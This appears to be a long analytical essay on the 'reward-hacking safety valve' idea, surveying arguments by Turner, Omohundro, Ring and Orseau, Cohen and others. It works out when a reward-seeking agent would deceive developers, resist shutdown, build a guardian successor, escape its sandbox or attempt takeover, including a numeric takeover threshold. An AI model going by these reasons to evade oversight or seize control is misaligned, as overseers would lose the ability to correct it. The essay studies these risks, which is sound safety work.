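Turner also pointed out that an agent's choices affect its own training. Suppose an agent has always earned a reward of 1 for reaching a raspberry, and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it understands its training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, at the expense of raspberries. It can then avoid that change by staying out of the maze. A critic replied that an agent able to predict the change should also be able to predict the reward, and would go and get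 it. In the critic's view, EfficientZero, a system that plans with a learned model of its environment, would do this.

The two sides disagree partly about timing. Another participant in the discussion suggested that while reward still closely matches success at the task, an agent might come to want to do the task, get the reward, or both. If it came to want to do the task and became capable enough to protect that goal before reward and task success diverged, Turner's account would hold. Christiano's account is more convincing for language models that practise on automatically graded tasks, because they have learned what a grader is before this training starts and encounter faulty tests throughout it.

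Christiano's reply lowers a, the probability in the previous section that training produces an agent with no interest in reward. It does not refute premise 2, which is about what such an agent would do. It also does not establish how much of the reduction in a goes to long-run reward-seekers, who would defend the channel, and how much to the kinds of reward-seeker for which the valve might work.

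### How much an AI must understand to refuse

*The Lebowski Theorem* replies to Omohundro on behalf of the valve's supporters. Developers define winning for the chess machine with a function that decides who won and a counter for the results. The machine may be clever enough to know that they didn't mean for it to tamper with the counter, but it would have no reason to care. The reply also extends the essay's argument from consistency to what the AI understands. If an AI can understand winning at chess robustly enough to reject every clever way of cheating, it should be able to understand "cause no harm" just as robustly, and alignment would then be easy.

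This is a reasonable complaint about the chess machine, which Omohundro assumed would represent games and wins correctly. But an agent can reject the hack without having the right goal. The AI that fills the universe with microscopic chess pieces has badly misunderstood chess, but it still gains nothing from a higher counter. The critics' objection to the valve requires only that the AI's goal be about something other than reward, and training can produce a wrong goal of this kind in many ways. In Turner's coin-like cases, for example, the agent learns to seek something that merely accompanied reward.

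A commenter on the essay proposed that an AI of this kind would still look for shortcuts that it did not regard as cheating. It would reject wireheading and deceiving its own sensors, then choose the easiest remaining way to satisfy its goal. A paperclip maximiser might conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop. That would be a safety valve of a sort, but it would depend on the AI's beliefs about cosmology, and making its reward easy to hack would not help bring it about.

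Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that even an agent with a utility function over states of the world might wirehead from within. In *Superintelligence and wireheading* he divides such an agent into modules that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict their results, rate those results, and choose the plan with the highest-rated results. If the choosing module became very good at predicting ratings, it might start choosing actions that led the rating module to give inflated ratings later, or that rewired it to do so. It would then have a reason to protect the rating module so that the high ratings continued.

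A commenter asked why designers would train the choosing module to raise future ratings when its task is to make the best choice now, and added that the rating module would have to approve any plan to gain more resources. These are good objections to the design Armstrong describes, but they depend on each module keeping to its assigned task as it becomes more capable, which Armstrong was questioning. If he is right, premise 2 has another exception, but it does little to help the case for the valve, because an agent whose choosing module has taken control of its ratings has something to defend, much like a long-run reward-seeker.

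### Reward as a means

An agent may not want reward itself but still want something that reward can bring. In one forum post's thought experiment, aliens train a captive human to predict alien text, and operate on the human's brain after every wrong answer. When a careless instructor leaves the answers in view, the human copies them to avoid surgery, despite not caring about the score.

An AI could treat its training in the same way. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Redwood Research considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. If it is competent, it will try to gain influence once its developers deploy it, because influence leads to more paperclips. Earning high reward in training helps it gain that influence, so training selects for it even though it does not value reward itself. Such an AI might well take an easy hack if that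 kept its score up, and would then continue to pursue paperclips from a more secure position.

An agent that does not pursue reward might also want to control the reward channel so that nobody could use it to change the agent's goals. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, observes that agents with most sets of values would act to prevent further changes to those values. He considers the problem worse for an agent that learns on the job, because its present values guide its actions throughout and give it many chances to influence what it learns. In a remark included in Turner's essay, the researcher Quintin Pope applies this to the reward button. He thinks an AI would probably want to control the button to keep its values from changing in ways it would not endorse, and he counts this as seeking power, not reward.

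The mathematics of training shows how an open valve could help it. Many training methods compare each reward with an average, b, so that the change to the network becomes

Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇log π(a | s)

If the agent sets its reward to the same value every time, whether the maximum or any other, the average soon settles at that value, R − b becomes zero, and training no longer changes the network. A valve that lets an AI hold its reward at the maximum therefore also lets it protect its goals from further reinforcement learning. Its developers could still shut it down or retrain it by other means, but they would have given up one way of correcting it.

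A single large hack has the opposite effect. R would be far above b, so the update would strongly reinforce whatever the agent had just done to get the reward. An agent that wanted to keep its goals would have Gandhi's reason to avoid this. The same agent could still want permanent control of the reward channel, so developers who saw it leave an easy hack alone could not conclude that it would leave the channel alone.

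Designers could avoid both effects by connecting the valve only to a stored record that training does not use. Redwood Research similarly distinguishes changing the reward in the log files from changing the reward that training uses. An agent with other goals could neither protect nor endanger those goals by altering the stored record, so it would normally ignore the valve. The valve would then be harmless but useless against that agent. But an agent that knows its developers will treat the hack as a sign that it is no longer dangerous might alter the record to make them less cautious.

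### Hacks out of habit

A model with a reflexive reward hack doesn't want reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It may have learned to do this because skipping tests once earned reward, as Turner's robot learned to pick up rubbish. If the developers said that skipping tests no longer earned reward, a reward-seeker that believed them would stop, but a model acting purely from habit would continue.

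A model that isn't driven by a desire for reward doesn't stop acting once it has hacked its reward. Redwood Research similarly argues that satiation can remove a reward-seeker's reason to cheat but has no effect on a habit that never depended on wanting reward.

Repeated hacking is common in current models. In an experiment from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played runs of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in which they could find the hidden solution, and their memory carried over between games. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but once a model had used it, it was almost certain to use it again. The experiment doesn't establish whether models repeated the hack from habit or to win the next game, since remembering it would allow both. It does show that a successful hack need not reduce a model's tendency to hack again.

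Habits of this kind could also mislead developers about whether an easily hacked reward works as a safety measure. A weak model might hack its reward repeatedly in tests, which would seem to confirm that AIs prefer hacking their reward to doing anything worse. A more capable successor with its own goals might have lost the habit or might use the reward channel for other purposes.

Redwood Research considers reflexive hacks easier to spot and train away than a general desire for reward. It suggests, for example, occasionally changing the reward, even reversing it, and telling the model about the change. A model acting on a fixed habit would then get less reward. But this method works by pushing the model to consider reward before it acts, so removing the habit this way could produce a reward-seeker.

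## Agents that pursue reward over the long run

An agent that pursues reward over the long run would use a hack that agents with other goals would ignore. Critics of this safety measure worry about what it would do afterwards. Once it holds its reward at the maximum, it cannot raise the reward of any single step, but it can still raise the chance that the reward continues. People may repair the reward channel, the power may fail, and hardware wears out. The agent would have no use for its abilities except to protect its reward from these threats.

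The AI in the 2019 thread wants current to flow in a wire. A short circuit would satisfy it only for a moment, because batteries run down, wires corrode and laboratory staff pull plugs. The AI values current in the distant future as well as now, so it never has enough.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards from now to the end of time. The agent's best policy includes making sure that humans don't turn off its computer or stop it from hacking its reward. If humans would shut it down on discovering the hack, it has to wait until it has a workable plan for taking over. It therefore has a reason to preserve itself and deceive people long before it hacks its reward. The 2019 proposal relied on AIs hacking their reward early and going no further. A long-run reward-seeker that understood its situation would instead behave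 well while it became more capable, and hack its reward late.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out a formal version of this argument. Their agent is a relative of AIXI, the idealised reward-maximiser. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1 and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the next m steps, all weighted equally. This window moves forward with the agent, so there are always m more steps to count.

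Ring and Orseau then put a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings. The box stands for any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its observations, including its reward, before they reach it. An agent that knows about the box can set its reward to 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. On a scale where full reward throughout is worth 1, using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most 1 − P(1 − r̄), because the agent could hope for full reward only if there were no box. It will therefore use the box no later than when

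P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, while one that expects 0.9 may wait until it is about 91 per cent sure. Doing well at the intended task delays the hack, but an agent that expects any average below 1 will use the box once it is sure enough that the box exists.

Up to this point, nothing can damage the agent, so it has nothing to lose by deluding itself. In the second part of the paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's program inside the environment, where the environment can read and rewrite it. They also define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original program is intact and 0 if it is not. They then consider a special case with only two possible programs, the original reward-seeker and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and makes the box report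 a reward of 0. The original program can make the box report 1 forever. Reward is then 1 exactly when the original program is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility, so the two agents have the same best policy.

In this special case, the delusion box falsifies the agent's reward but lets true information about the world through. Ring and Orseau compare the box with human drug use and point out that their reward-seeker, unlike a human user, keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. It would remember to secure its power supply, whereas the rats in Olds and Milner's experiment forgot to eat.

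Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems. The equivalence holds for an optimal agent in the special case, and they think it is reasonable to expect, though they don't prove, that a learning agent would come to behave in much the same way. Survival doesn't always require violence. They list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways a goal-seeking agent could get a safe place to use the box. They also describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent tries a particular action. After enough experience, the agent never tries that action again, even if it has become harmless. A strong wish to survive can therefore make an agent timid as well as aggressive, depending on how dangerous it believes each option is.

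Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also uses the delusion box, because they define its goal as a pattern in its observations, and false observations satisfy that goal as well as true ones. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts their result for reward-seekers and proposes avoiding it with agents that apply their utility function to a model of the world. Omohundro's chess machine is an agent of this kind, so his claim that it would leave its counter alone is compatible with Ring and Orseau's result.

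### The message and its meaning

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider what an agent would infer from its reward. Designers send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that the satisfactory thing is the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because the agent observes a reward only when one has been sent.

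The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a "magic box" that shows a number, which the agent reads through a camera. The agent can suppose that its goal concerns either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera, and it could test which by holding a card marked 1 in front of the lens. If the camera's reading counts, the card works, and the agent will try to raise the probability that the camera reads a 1 forever. More energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human will damage the camera, so the agent would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

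Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* sets out the six assumptions behind the paper's conclusion:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
3. It is not likely to have a strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical reward signal.
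4. It can test this hypothesis against the intended one at little cost.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to interfere with its reward, and the last two make it likely to succeed against human opposition. Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent that plans over the long term in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die. "Sufficiently advanced" means able to take over the world if it tried, so the conclusion does not cover AIs at roughly human level.

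Cohen doubts some of these assumptions in particular settings. An agent that has only ever seen chess boards might be strongly biased towards believing that reward comes from winning at chess, which would violate the third assumption. But Cohen expects most economically useful agents to model the real world, including the machinery that delivers their reward. Confining an agent and its operator together in a sealed room might violate the fifth assumption. Cohen nevertheless gives at most a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously advanced agent from incautious developers would violate at least one assumption, and calls that figure optimistic.

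The first assumption has drawn the most criticism, because Cohen takes it to imply that the agent deliberately works out where reward comes from and pursues it. Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. It can do well only by finding out what earns reward in each game, and Cohen expects it to try the same strategy elsewhere. A commenter replied with a variant of Gandhi's pill, in which a monk knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but still declines them. This is a good reply on the question of how many AIs will seek reward, but premise 3 of the dilemma doesn't need the disputed step, because a long-run reward-seeker already has reward as its goal.

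The same commenter asked how a catastrophe follows from the six assumptions, when the first few show only that the agent may interfere with its reward. The link is the claim that more energy always makes the reward safer. An exact maximiser with nothing else to do would take even a tiny improvement if it gave up nothing to get it. But an agent that is already 99.99 per cent sure of keeping its reward can gain at most another 0.01 per cent, so it would be worse off trying to seize the world's energy if the added risk of defeat were greater than that. Whether the agent attacks therefore depends on how safe its reward already is and how likely it is to win.

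### The takeover threshold

An invented example makes the comparison exact. An agent has hacked its reward channel, which now pays 1 per step. At each step there is a probability q that the developers shut it down, after which it receives nothing. If it carries on quietly, it collects the first reward for certain, the second with probability 1 − q, the third with probability (1 − q)², and so on. With discount factor γ, quiet hacking is worth

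1 + γ(1 − q) + γ²(1 − q)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − q))

The agent could instead try to seize and defend the channel. The attempt succeeds at once with probability p, and the reward then continues forever. If it fails, the agent gets nothing. The attempt is worth p/(1 − γ), which exceeds the value of quiet hacking whenever p is greater than

p* = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − q))

This is the takeover threshold, the chance of success above which seizing and defending the channel beats hacking it quietly. The table gives the threshold for more and less patient agents and more and less vigilant developers.

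| Discount factor γ | Threshold when q = 0.001 | Threshold when q = 0.01 | Threshold when q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If the developers have a 1 per cent chance of shutting the agent down at each step, an impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.9 needs to be about 92 per cent sure of winning before it tries. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent will try even if its chance of winning is only 10 per cent. If a step is a day, an agent with that discount factor is not especially patient, since it values a reward two years away about half as much as an immediate one.

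In the bottom row, more vigilance makes the agent more willing to gamble. If the developers raise the chance of shutdown from 1 to 10 per cent per step, the most patient agent's threshold falls from 9 to 1 per cent. To leave it with no reason to try, the same precautions would also have to cut its chance of winning to 1 per cent or less. Better physical and computer security helps by directly lowering p, the chance of winning, while a believable promise to leave the agent running would help by lowering q, the chance of shutdown.

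The example probably understates how much impatience protects against takeover, because real takeovers take time. Suppose the agent must first go without reward for 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, even a takeover that was certain to succeed would be worth only about 1.2, compared with 9.2 for quiet hacking. With a discount factor of 0.999, the delay reduces the value of a takeover by only 2 per cent. But every agent that gives the future any weight prefers an immediate and certain takeover to quiet hacking, so designers who aim for a small discount factor also need takeover to be slow or unreliable.

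*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses the same expression for the value of staying under human control. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds but carries a one-off penalty C. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, staying under control is worth about 50 steps of reward, and a takeover is worth 99 steps minus C. The agent therefore attacks unless C exceeds about 49 steps. Saklakov also argues that if the agent loses nothing by attacking, rational humans who know this will try to shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. Developers watching an AI with a hacked reward would face this problem. Their fear of an attack makes a shutdown more likely, which gives the agent a stronger reason to attack.

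An agent above the threshold may also do better by waiting. The agent with a discount factor of 0.999 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown might have a 20 per cent chance of winning now but expect a 90 per cent chance in 50 steps. Quiet hacking forever would then be worth about 91, and an immediate attempt 200. Hacking quietly for 50 steps and then attacking would be worth about 557, despite a roughly 40 per cent chance of being shut down first. The developers could therefore infer little about the agent's intentions from 50 peaceful steps.

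### Laziness

An AI that already receives maximum reward could still attempt conquest, because effort matters to a reward-seeker only if it reduces reward. After the hack, the channel gives 1 per step whether the agent rests or builds defences. Designers could deduct a little reward for every action, but the deduction would pass through the channel that the agent now controls. For the agent with a discount factor of 0.999, an attempt with an even chance of success is worth 500, against 91 for quiet hacking, so even a penalty beyond its control would have to exceed 400 steps of full reward to deter it.

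In another forum discussion, a participant observed that few addicts are evil geniuses, since someone who can delay gratification long enough to learn how to dominate the world is hardly behaving like an addict. Someone replied that a planning AI isn't driven by gratification. It would calculate the least it had to do to secure its reward, do that, and devote everything else to the reward itself. This reply is convincing for an agent that plans far ahead to get reward. An agent that takes whatever reward is closest might well behave like an addict, but it would not be pursuing reward over the long run.

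### Edited expectations

A participant in the 2019 thread suggested that the AI could edit its own expectations instead of taking over. If it can rewrite its reward, it can also rewrite the part of itself that predicts the future, so that it becomes certain of surviving and sees no threat to guard against.

The reply was that the agent decides whether to make this edit using the expectations it has now. Suppose it currently values its future under quiet hacking at 91, and the edit would make it believe that the figure was 1,000. It expects that after the edit it would still receive reward worth 91, or less if false confidence made it less careful, so the edit gains it nothing. Overwriting the reward is different, because the agent correctly expects to receive more reward as a result.

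Ring and Orseau built this feature into their agent, which predicts how each possible future version of its program would act and values the results by its current utility function. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt, Filan and colleagues concluded that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges the future in this way. That result is reassuring when the agent has good goals, but a long-run reward-seeker that judges the future this way also stays determined to guard the reward channel.

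The suggestion could still work on an agent that fails to recognise itself. The thread describes a robot that notices a strong link between its reward and a number inside a program, without realising that the program is its own. If that program rates the robot's plans, and the robot fixes the rating at a huge value, every plan looks equally good from then on and the robot has no reason to defend anything. The valve would have worked, but only because the robot was able to edit the program without knowing it was its own. More capable agents are less likely to make that mistake.

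### Infinite reward

A related hope is that an AI could give itself so much reward that nothing else would matter to it. An infinite reward, like the one in the 2022 thread, would leave the AI indifferent between all plans. But in another forum exchange, one participant argued that such an AI would still care about time and therefore about surviving.

That is wrong for an infinite reward, but the participant's conclusion holds for any finite reward, and a computer normally stores a reward as a finite number. If the hacked channel gives M per step instead of 1, quiet hacking is worth M/(1 − γ(1 − q)) and an attempted takeover is worth pM/(1 − γ). M cancels out when the two are compared, so the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the reward. Increasing the hack's reward therefore gives the agent a stronger reason to use the hack without making it less inclined to defend it.

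To become indifferent, the agent would have to change both its reward and the part of itself that compares plans. The same participant cited Ring and Orseau's paper as the mathematical argument for a survival motive, but noted that it assumes the AI cannot rewire all of its planning. Their special case does exclude such rewiring, since the only alternative to the original program is one that receives no reward. But a reward-seeker that could rewire its planning would judge the change by its present expectations, and would expect no more reward from it than from a well-defended reward channel.

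### Flight

An AI could protect its reward channel without fighting over it. One forum participant thought that an AI would find it simpler and less risky to build a spaceship, take the reward button on board and leave. In this scenario, an AI with a large enough battery could keep pressing the button undisturbed in intergalactic space for longer than the stars will last.

Others replied that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might try to seize the button, so the AI would be safer if it eliminated those people first. They added that an AI hoping to press the button until the end of the universe could use every star it could reach. The argument about stars applies only to extremely patient agents. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent values a reward 10,000 steps away at less than a twenty-thousandth of the same reward now. The argument about rivals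 is harder to answer, but its strength depends on whether attacking people would be safer for the AI than escaping from them.

The threshold calculation can include the choice between escape and takeover. Suppose the agent with a discount factor of 0.999 has a 90 per cent chance of escaping, and then a one in 10,000 chance per step of losing its reward to an accident or a pursuer. Trying to escape is worth about 818. A takeover attempt with an even chance of success is worth 500, so the agent tries to escape. If its chance of winning rises to 95 per cent, a takeover attempt is worth 950, which is more than the 909 it would get from an escape that was certain to succeed. With these numbers, escape is the better choice for a moderately powerful AI, and takeover is better for one that is almost certain to win, provided that the takeover removes every remaining danger.

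*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) uses Saklakov's model to develop the case for leaving in more detail. Potapov imagines an AI that gradually builds an industrial base away from Earth. In the early stages the base still needs precision parts and replacement equipment from Earth, so a war would cut off its supplies when it needed them most. The AI would become independent sooner by cooperating. In Saklakov's model, the prospect of leaving therefore makes an early attack worse for the AI, and the risk of shutdown falls without one as the base grows.

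Potapov's argument is qualitative, and it does not imply that the incentive to tamper with reward disappears. Potapov expects control over machines' reward to matter more in space, where supervision is looser. Humans may also be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and the AI may be unable to show that it won't exploit a chance to take over. Premise 3 still needs a qualification, because a long-run reward-seeker might leave Earth with its reward channel and harm nobody. Developers could not count on this, because the AI would leave only if leaving looked better than fighting, and until then they would have an increasingly capable reward-seeker on Earth.

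### Successors that guard the channel

A long-run reward-seeker can also get something else to defend its reward. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* raises this possibility as an objection to a proposed off-switch. The AI would plan as if nobody could ever press the switch, so it would have no reason to stop them. Cohen replies that the AI might first start a "helper agent" to gain power and protect the original's reward. Switching off the original would then achieve little, because a very capable agent would remain active with the sole goal of securing the reward channel of a computer that might no longer be running.

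The original AI can do this without foreseeing the off-switch. It can imagine someone unplugging or bombing its computer, and a plan that needed its continued input would be unnecessarily fragile. Cohen expects a competent agent to make a plan that would continue even if contact with the agent were lost, and to hide the plan until people are powerless to stop it.

In the threshold example, a guardian reduces the damage from a shutdown. If the guardian can keep the reward coming after the developers act, the original AI can let them approach without resistance. The valve would then seem to have worked, as it would with the AI in the 2019 thread that burned out its own circuits. How much the AI gains from a guardian depends on what it counts as reward. The AI that wants current in a wire can get it without running. Ring and Orseau's agent gets its reward only while its program is intact, so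 its guardian would have to prevent a shutdown or restart the program afterwards.

Building a guardian is risky for the AI too, because it would have to give another capable system the right goal, and its own designers failed to do that. It might therefore decide not to try. If it tried and got the goal wrong, the developers would face a second powerful agent with unknown aims, and shutting down the first would not remove the second.

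## Agents that want reward only for the task at hand

A guardian or a spaceship is useful to an AI only if the AI cares about reward that arrives later. A short-run reward-seeker doesn't. At each step t it chooses the action with the highest expected total of

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

where n is the last step of the current episode. Reward after step n has a weight of exactly zero, even if it would be enormous and certain.

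An agent that wants reward only for the task at hand would take the hack. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers a bug that lets such an agent overwrite the reward that training uses. The agent would exploit the bug even if its program failed the tests and the logs showed a low score. Once the episode is over, it no longer cares about the reward channel, so developers can repair the channel or delete the agent without taking away anything it wanted. Until then, it has the same reason as any reward-seeker to keep people from interfering. A hack left open for such agents should therefore give the reward immediately and end the episode.

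Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that comes close to this. Developers give an AI full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container, and truthfully tell it so. A short-run reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum even if it knows the developers may then not release it. It may not believe the offer, though, since the developers could interrupt it and train against what it had just done. If they did so regularly, they might only teach it to distrust honest tests.

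The definition also depends on what counts as an episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one, which need not be a single conversation. If developers score a model's work and separately score its confession about how it did the work, one conversation contains two episodes. A short-run reward-seeker could cheat in the first and confess in the second. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, similarly separates the "intuitive" episode, which people pick out for convenience, from the "incentivized" episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to do well. If a company treats each day's work as an episode but scores its model on monthly sales, the model may care about the whole month.

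An AI that seeks reward only as a means to later power, like the paperclip-seeking AI described earlier, would look like a short-run reward-seeker in ordinary training. But it would have good reason to refuse a conspicuous hack, because being caught would prevent it from gaining that power.

### Three kinds of short-sightedness

People call an agent short-sighted, or myopic, when it discounts the future heavily, when its interest in reward stops at a fixed point, or when it doesn't foresee the long run. Here, "short-run reward-seeker" means only the second kind of agent.

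With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward 20 steps away is worth about a millionth of the same reward now. That is usually too little to affect an agent's choices, but it is enough to make an agent that has already maximised its reward prefer a defended channel to an undefended one. The agent also never stops wanting reward, because there is always a next step. The same is true of Ring and Orseau's agent, whose window of future steps moves forward with it.

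An agent that wants reward only until the episode ends has less reward left to protect as the episode goes on, and none after it ends. This holds even if the agent understands the distant future perfectly.

An agent that doesn't foresee the long run may behave just as harmlessly for a while, like the AI in the 2019 thread that burns itself out before it has thought about the future. But such an agent may value future reward a great deal. It will also tend to learn about the long run as it becomes more capable, so its ignorance is a poor basis for a valve intended for very capable AIs.

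### When a reward-maximiser prefers to die

A hard stop makes an agent indifferent to what comes afterwards. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) asked when a reward-maximising agent would actively want to stop existing. They studied AIXI and some related agents, and defined death as the point after which an agent receives no observations or rewards and takes no actions. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as the probability of death. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent assigns a 3 per cent probability to dying at the next step.

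They prove that a reward-maximiser treats death exactly like receiving a reward of 0 forever. Whether it prefers to die therefore depends on where zero lies on its reward scale. The main results assume that the agent knows its environment and always has at least one action whose expected value isn't zero. If its rewards are bounded and never negative, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If they are bounded and always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Moving the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. In standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences.

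If a long-run reward-seeker is rewarded on a scale from −1 to 0 and hacks its channel to receive 0 at every step, it has no reason to resist shutdown, which would also give it 0. It would still resist developers who wanted to repair the channel and put it back to work for negative reward. The valve could therefore work on a long-run reward-seeker that expects deletion rather than repair, provided that the hack cannot give it more than 0. If the agent can write a reward of 1 into the channel, shutdown would end that reward, so the agent again has a reason to resist.

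Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a trip wire. An AI that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, and its designers wouldn't have to specify in advance what level of competence was too dangerous. Martin and colleagues accept that such an AI would itself be dangerous, and that a fairly safe way for it to die is hard to design. An AI that couldn't reach its off-switch might, for example, threaten people until they destroyed it.

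These results are about idealised agents that no computer could run, and may not carry over to trained networks. For example, when training compares each score with an average, subtracting 1 from every score changes nothing, so a network won't learn to prefer shutdown just because its scores are negative.

Martin and colleagues also found that an agent learning about its environment can never observe its own death, so each step it survives strengthens its belief that it is safe. AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes approaches zero, whatever the true risk, although it may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An agent that reasoned this way about a hacked reward would become less worried about shutdown the longer it kept the reward, and so less inclined to fight. But the result describes the limit of endless experience,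 and a capable AI might have many chances to attack before its estimate of the risk became small.

### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent that seeks reward only within the current episode, and tried to prove that it would not seek power in the outside world. The agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. If nobody presses the button, the episode ends at a time limit.

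BoMAI acts only to maximise reward in the current episode. Nothing it prints can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it is maximising. It therefore gains nothing by persuading the operator to go out and seize power on its behalf. The reward scale also matters. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the zeros that follow once the door opens would be the best rewards available, and BoMAI would try to get the operator to leave immediately.

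The design doesn't rely on keeping the agent ignorant of the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which uses the same room, points out that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists without observing it. The agent's beliefs about its reward are a harder problem. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and everything it has experienced could fit either the account that its reward is the number the operator types or the account that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. If BoMAI believed the second account, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that tampered with the memory cell after the episode had ended, as though the reward for that episode could still change.

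Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that follows events outside the room should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. BoMAI initially gives a model with ℓ cells of working memory a weight proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalises memory more heavily. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts for an episode doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. They prove that the probability that BoMAI will use only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

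The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for the last assumption is indirect. Among better-than-average agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't limit how many episodes may pass before BoMAI settles on benign models, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

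BoMAI might also seek power inside the room, where the operator is. Cohen and colleagues expect it to give the operator convincing answers, whether or not those answers are correct. They consider this failure safe because people could find the faults and try again.

BoMAI's designers want it to earn its reward by doing useful work, so it is not itself a valve. But any valve for short-run reward-seekers faces the memory cell problem. An agent that cares only about its score for this task may still care about tomorrow if it thinks that score could be changed then.

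### Answers in exchange for identification

In August 2026 a forum post, *Why don't we just give AI the answers?*, proposed a valve for existing models. The post was a response to OpenAI's July incident and argued that the models involved had wanted only the correct answer to their task. They had worked hard to avoid interruption but seemed to have no plan for avoiding discovery afterwards. The post suggested leaving the answers outside the sandbox, where an escaped AI could easily find them, and asking the AI to identify itself in return.

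The simplest version is a public website that collects benchmark answers already published or leaked. The site explains that it is a safety project with no reason to deceive an AI. To get the answers, the AI signs a "guestbook" by naming the laboratory that trained it, and the site also records the AI's network address. The site then supplies the correct answers and notifies the laboratory. If the AI is still in training, its correct answer earns reward, which makes it more likely to identify itself next time. For answers that are still secret, laboratories would run a similar service on a monitored internal machine outside the sandbox.

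Under the proposal, an escaped AI can get its score without breaking into anyone else's computers, and the developers learn that it has escaped. One commenter thought the internal version was much better, because it could hold the grading information for every training task and because it would be hard to tell escaped AIs from curious people on a public site.

The author's biggest concern was that easier hacking would lead training to reinforce hacking in general. But the author argued that preventing reward hacking is almost impossible once an AI has left its sandbox or has access to the internet, so hacking with disclosure may be the least bad result. This argument is persuasive for AIs that would have escaped anyway, but advertising that answers are available outside the sandbox gives an AI that would have stayed a new reason to leave.

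For tasks with no known answer, such as finding a counterexample to an open conjecture, a commenter suggested that the grader also accept a special key, a string left somewhere easy to find outside the sandbox. This is closer to the original idea of a valve, because the key earns full reward without any work on the task. Another commenter thought the key should change each time, because a model that had learned a fixed key could keep using it without leaving its sandbox or revealing itself. In the revised version, each task comes with a random string, and an outside operator digitally signs any string an AI sends. The grader accepts the signed string as a success. The commenter would tell models about the arrangement and train them to use it, which would make the service more credible but also give them practice at getting out of sandboxes.

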